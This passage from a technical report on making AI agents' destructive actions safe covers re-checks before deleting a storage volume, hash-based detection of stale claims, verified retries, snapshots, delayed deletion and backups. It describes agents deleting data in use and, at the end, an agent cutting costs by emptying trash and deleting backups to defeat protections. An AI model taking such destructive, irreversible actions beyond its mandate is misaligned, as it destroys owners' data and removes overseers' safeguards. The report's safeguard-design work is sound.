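| Desktop, no check | 6.51 s | 0.11 | 10% |

Even the longest of these intervals leaves little risk of an accidental change to volume 7 compared with the twenty minutes since the listing. Shortening the interval matters much more on a busy page, or when somebody is deliberately timing a change.

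Comparing the screen with an earlier screenshot also doesn't detect outdated information on a page that hasn't reloaded. Suppose the storage agent uses the provider's website and loaded the list of attachments at 14:00. At 14:20 the page may look the same, so both defences would allow the deletion. The agent has to reload the page, or the page has to update automatically.

### Showing the current value at the last moment

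A designer can show the agent the current value whenever it commits to an action, so that the agent doesn't have to decide whether to check. In *EnvOS*, this raised Claude Opus 5's correct clinic bookings from none to 15 of 16. For volume 7, the delete command could first return the current attachments and require the agent to confirm.

The look then needs no separate decision and hardly any extra work, so c is close to zero and the re-check rule almost always favours looking. But displaying the value starts a new check-to-action interval, which lasts until the agent confirms. The system can remove that interval too by accepting the confirmation only if the displayed version is still current, which protects against changes made after the display. The display helps the agent choose correctly, but an agent that misreads it can still confirm a bad deletion unless the system also refuses to delete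 any volume that a server is using.

### Refusing to use outdated facts

Agents also act on notes from earlier sessions, which may be days or weeks old. ERRAND, the scheduler described earlier, estimates how likely each note is to be out of date. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) instead compares each stored claim with its source.

When an agent verifies a claim, the software stores it with a hash of every value the claim depends on. A hash is a short code calculated from content, and it changes if the content changes. Before returning the claim for reuse, the software recalculates the hashes. If one differs, the software marks the claim as stale and doesn't return it, because the model could still use an old claim that came with a warning. If the new value isn't available, the software marks the claim as unprovable, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

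The hashes cover individual values, such as one entry in a table, because checking whole files would flag too many unaffected behaviours. In the tests, an update affected about 17 of 96 program behaviours, but checking whole files would have flagged about 88.

Hsu and colleagues had agents maintain a program based on a reference program in another language, which the agents could read but not run. The agents then received an updated reference with about 18 changed values and three missing definitions, and had to classify each of the 96 earlier claims as unaffected, affected or impossible to verify. In each session they had either the EA-Graph store, ordinary notes on what an earlier session had checked, or no record. The table shows the median F1 score over seven generated programs. A perfect score is 1, and missed claims and false alarms both lower it.

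| Record from earlier sessions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EA-Graph | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary notes | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| None | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Haiku did better with EA-Graph in all seven programs (p ≈ 0.016). Sonnet did so well without EA-Graph that the study couldn't show a clear benefit. Sonnet usually worked out the old values from the code it was maintaining, which still matched the previous reference. A storage agent doesn't have a copy of the earlier state like this, so it may depend more on its records.

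The 42 sessions also show that such a store can't make the next action safe, even when the out-of-date facts are correctly identified. One Haiku agent received the correct list of affected claims but argued itself out of several and missed most of them. Another correctly identified all 17 affected behaviours, then rewrote the program so badly that it went from passing 520 of 576 tests to passing none.

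The store also gives no warning about a dependency that nobody recorded. If the claim "volume 7 is safe to delete" includes a hash of the volume's name but not of its attachments, the claim will still appear current after the colleague attaches the database.

Recalculating a hash is a re-check, because the software has to read the source again. EA-Graph lowers c in the rule because a program can compare hundreds of values without involving the model. The agent then needs to examine only the claims that have changed. However, the source can still change between the comparison and the action.

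### Confirming the effect afterwards

An agent may also be wrong about what its last action did. A request can time out after the server has completed it, so an agent that retries without checking may send a message or make a payment twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a software layer that checks for the intended effect before repeating a call.

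After an unclear response, the software waits briefly and reads the current state. If the action took effect, it reports success. If the action clearly didn't take effect, it repeats the call. If the software can't tell, it waits and checks again. Each request also carries an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

The tests used a Gemini Flash-Lite model and two simulated office tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with 25 runs for each method and setting. At the highest fault rate, the new method reduced the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20% for customers and from 76% to 20% for invoices. It also raised the share of customers activated correctly from 64% to 100%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the ordinary agent was prompted to retry without checking.

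Most of the benefit seems to have come from checking rather than from more careful retries. In a separate test of the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full method and 58% for blind retries. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent errors when the second reading is itself out of date, for example because a server takes a few seconds to show a new message.

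The best time for the storage agent to make such a check is after it copies volume 7 to an archive and before it deletes the original. A check after the deletion is too late to prevent the loss, but if the original can be recovered for a limited time, the check may let somebody notice the mistake before that time runs out.

### Snapshots and staged changes

The designs so far reduce the chance of a harmful action, while making actions undoable reduces L, the loss if a harmful action happens anyway. Being able to undo an action also protects against mistakes that no re-check would catch, such as those caused by a listing that always omits one type of server.

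*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviews several systems that make coding agents' actions undoable. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, so it can save or restore the agent's environment within milliseconds. Another system groups an agent's actions into transactions and reportedly could reverse all of them in its developers' own tests. YoloFS holds an agent's file changes in a staging area and lets somebody correct them from a snapshot. Its designers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

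A snapshot can restore only what it contains. If a coding agent sends an email or tells a storage provider to delete a volume, restoring the agent's own files won't unsend the email or recover the data, so the provider has to offer a way to undo the action.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

The simplest way to make deletion undoable in a storage system is to hide the volume at once and erase it later, as Railway's dashboard did with a 48-hour delay. Hiding volume 7 also helps the agent find out who needs it, because anybody who uses it will soon get an error and complain. If the agent instead left the volume alone for two days, it might learn nothing about who needs it.

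How much this helps depends on how quickly somebody notices. Suppose that restoring a volume in time costs 20, that losing it permanently costs 1,000, and that the time until somebody notices is random with a constant rate. If people notice after 10 hours on average, the chance that they do so within 48 hours is

1 − exp(−48/10) ≈ 99%

If the volume holds records that people open only about once a month, the chance is about 6%. An untested backup has a similar weakness. The table puts these chances into the earlier formula for expected loss, ρu + (1 − ρ)L, with c = 1 and hazards arriving at 0.001 per minute.

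| Protection | Expected loss from deleting a volume in use | A look starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | after about 1 minute |
| 48-hour delay, data in daily use | 28 | after about 36 minutes |
| 48-hour delay, data in monthly use | 937 | after about 1 minute |
| One backup that fails 1 time in 20 | 69 | after about 15 minutes |
| Two such backups that fail independently | 22 | after about 46 minutes |

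When people seldom use the data, a 48-hour delay hardly reduces the agent's need to check before acting. Even a 30-day delay would give them only a 63% chance of noticing a mistake in time. Asking the owner or keeping a separate backup protects such data better.

The last row applies only if the two backups fail for unrelated reasons. If the provider keeps both on the original volume, or one command deletes them along with it, they are no better than one backup. A separate backup should therefore be in a different place and need different credentials. It also has to be recent, unlike the three-month-old backup that PocketOS's founder recovered first.

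A quick look can still be useful with these safeguards in place. If a reading carries a penalty of 0.01 instead of 1, looking becomes worthwhile after about 27 seconds, even with two independent backups. Being able to undo an action matters most when looking is difficult, or when the agent has already looked and got the wrong answer.

The agent must also be unable to remove the protection. An agent told to cut storage costs has a reason to empty the trash and delete old backups, since both take up space. If its credentials allow that, it can end a 48-hour delay as soon as it starts its next task.
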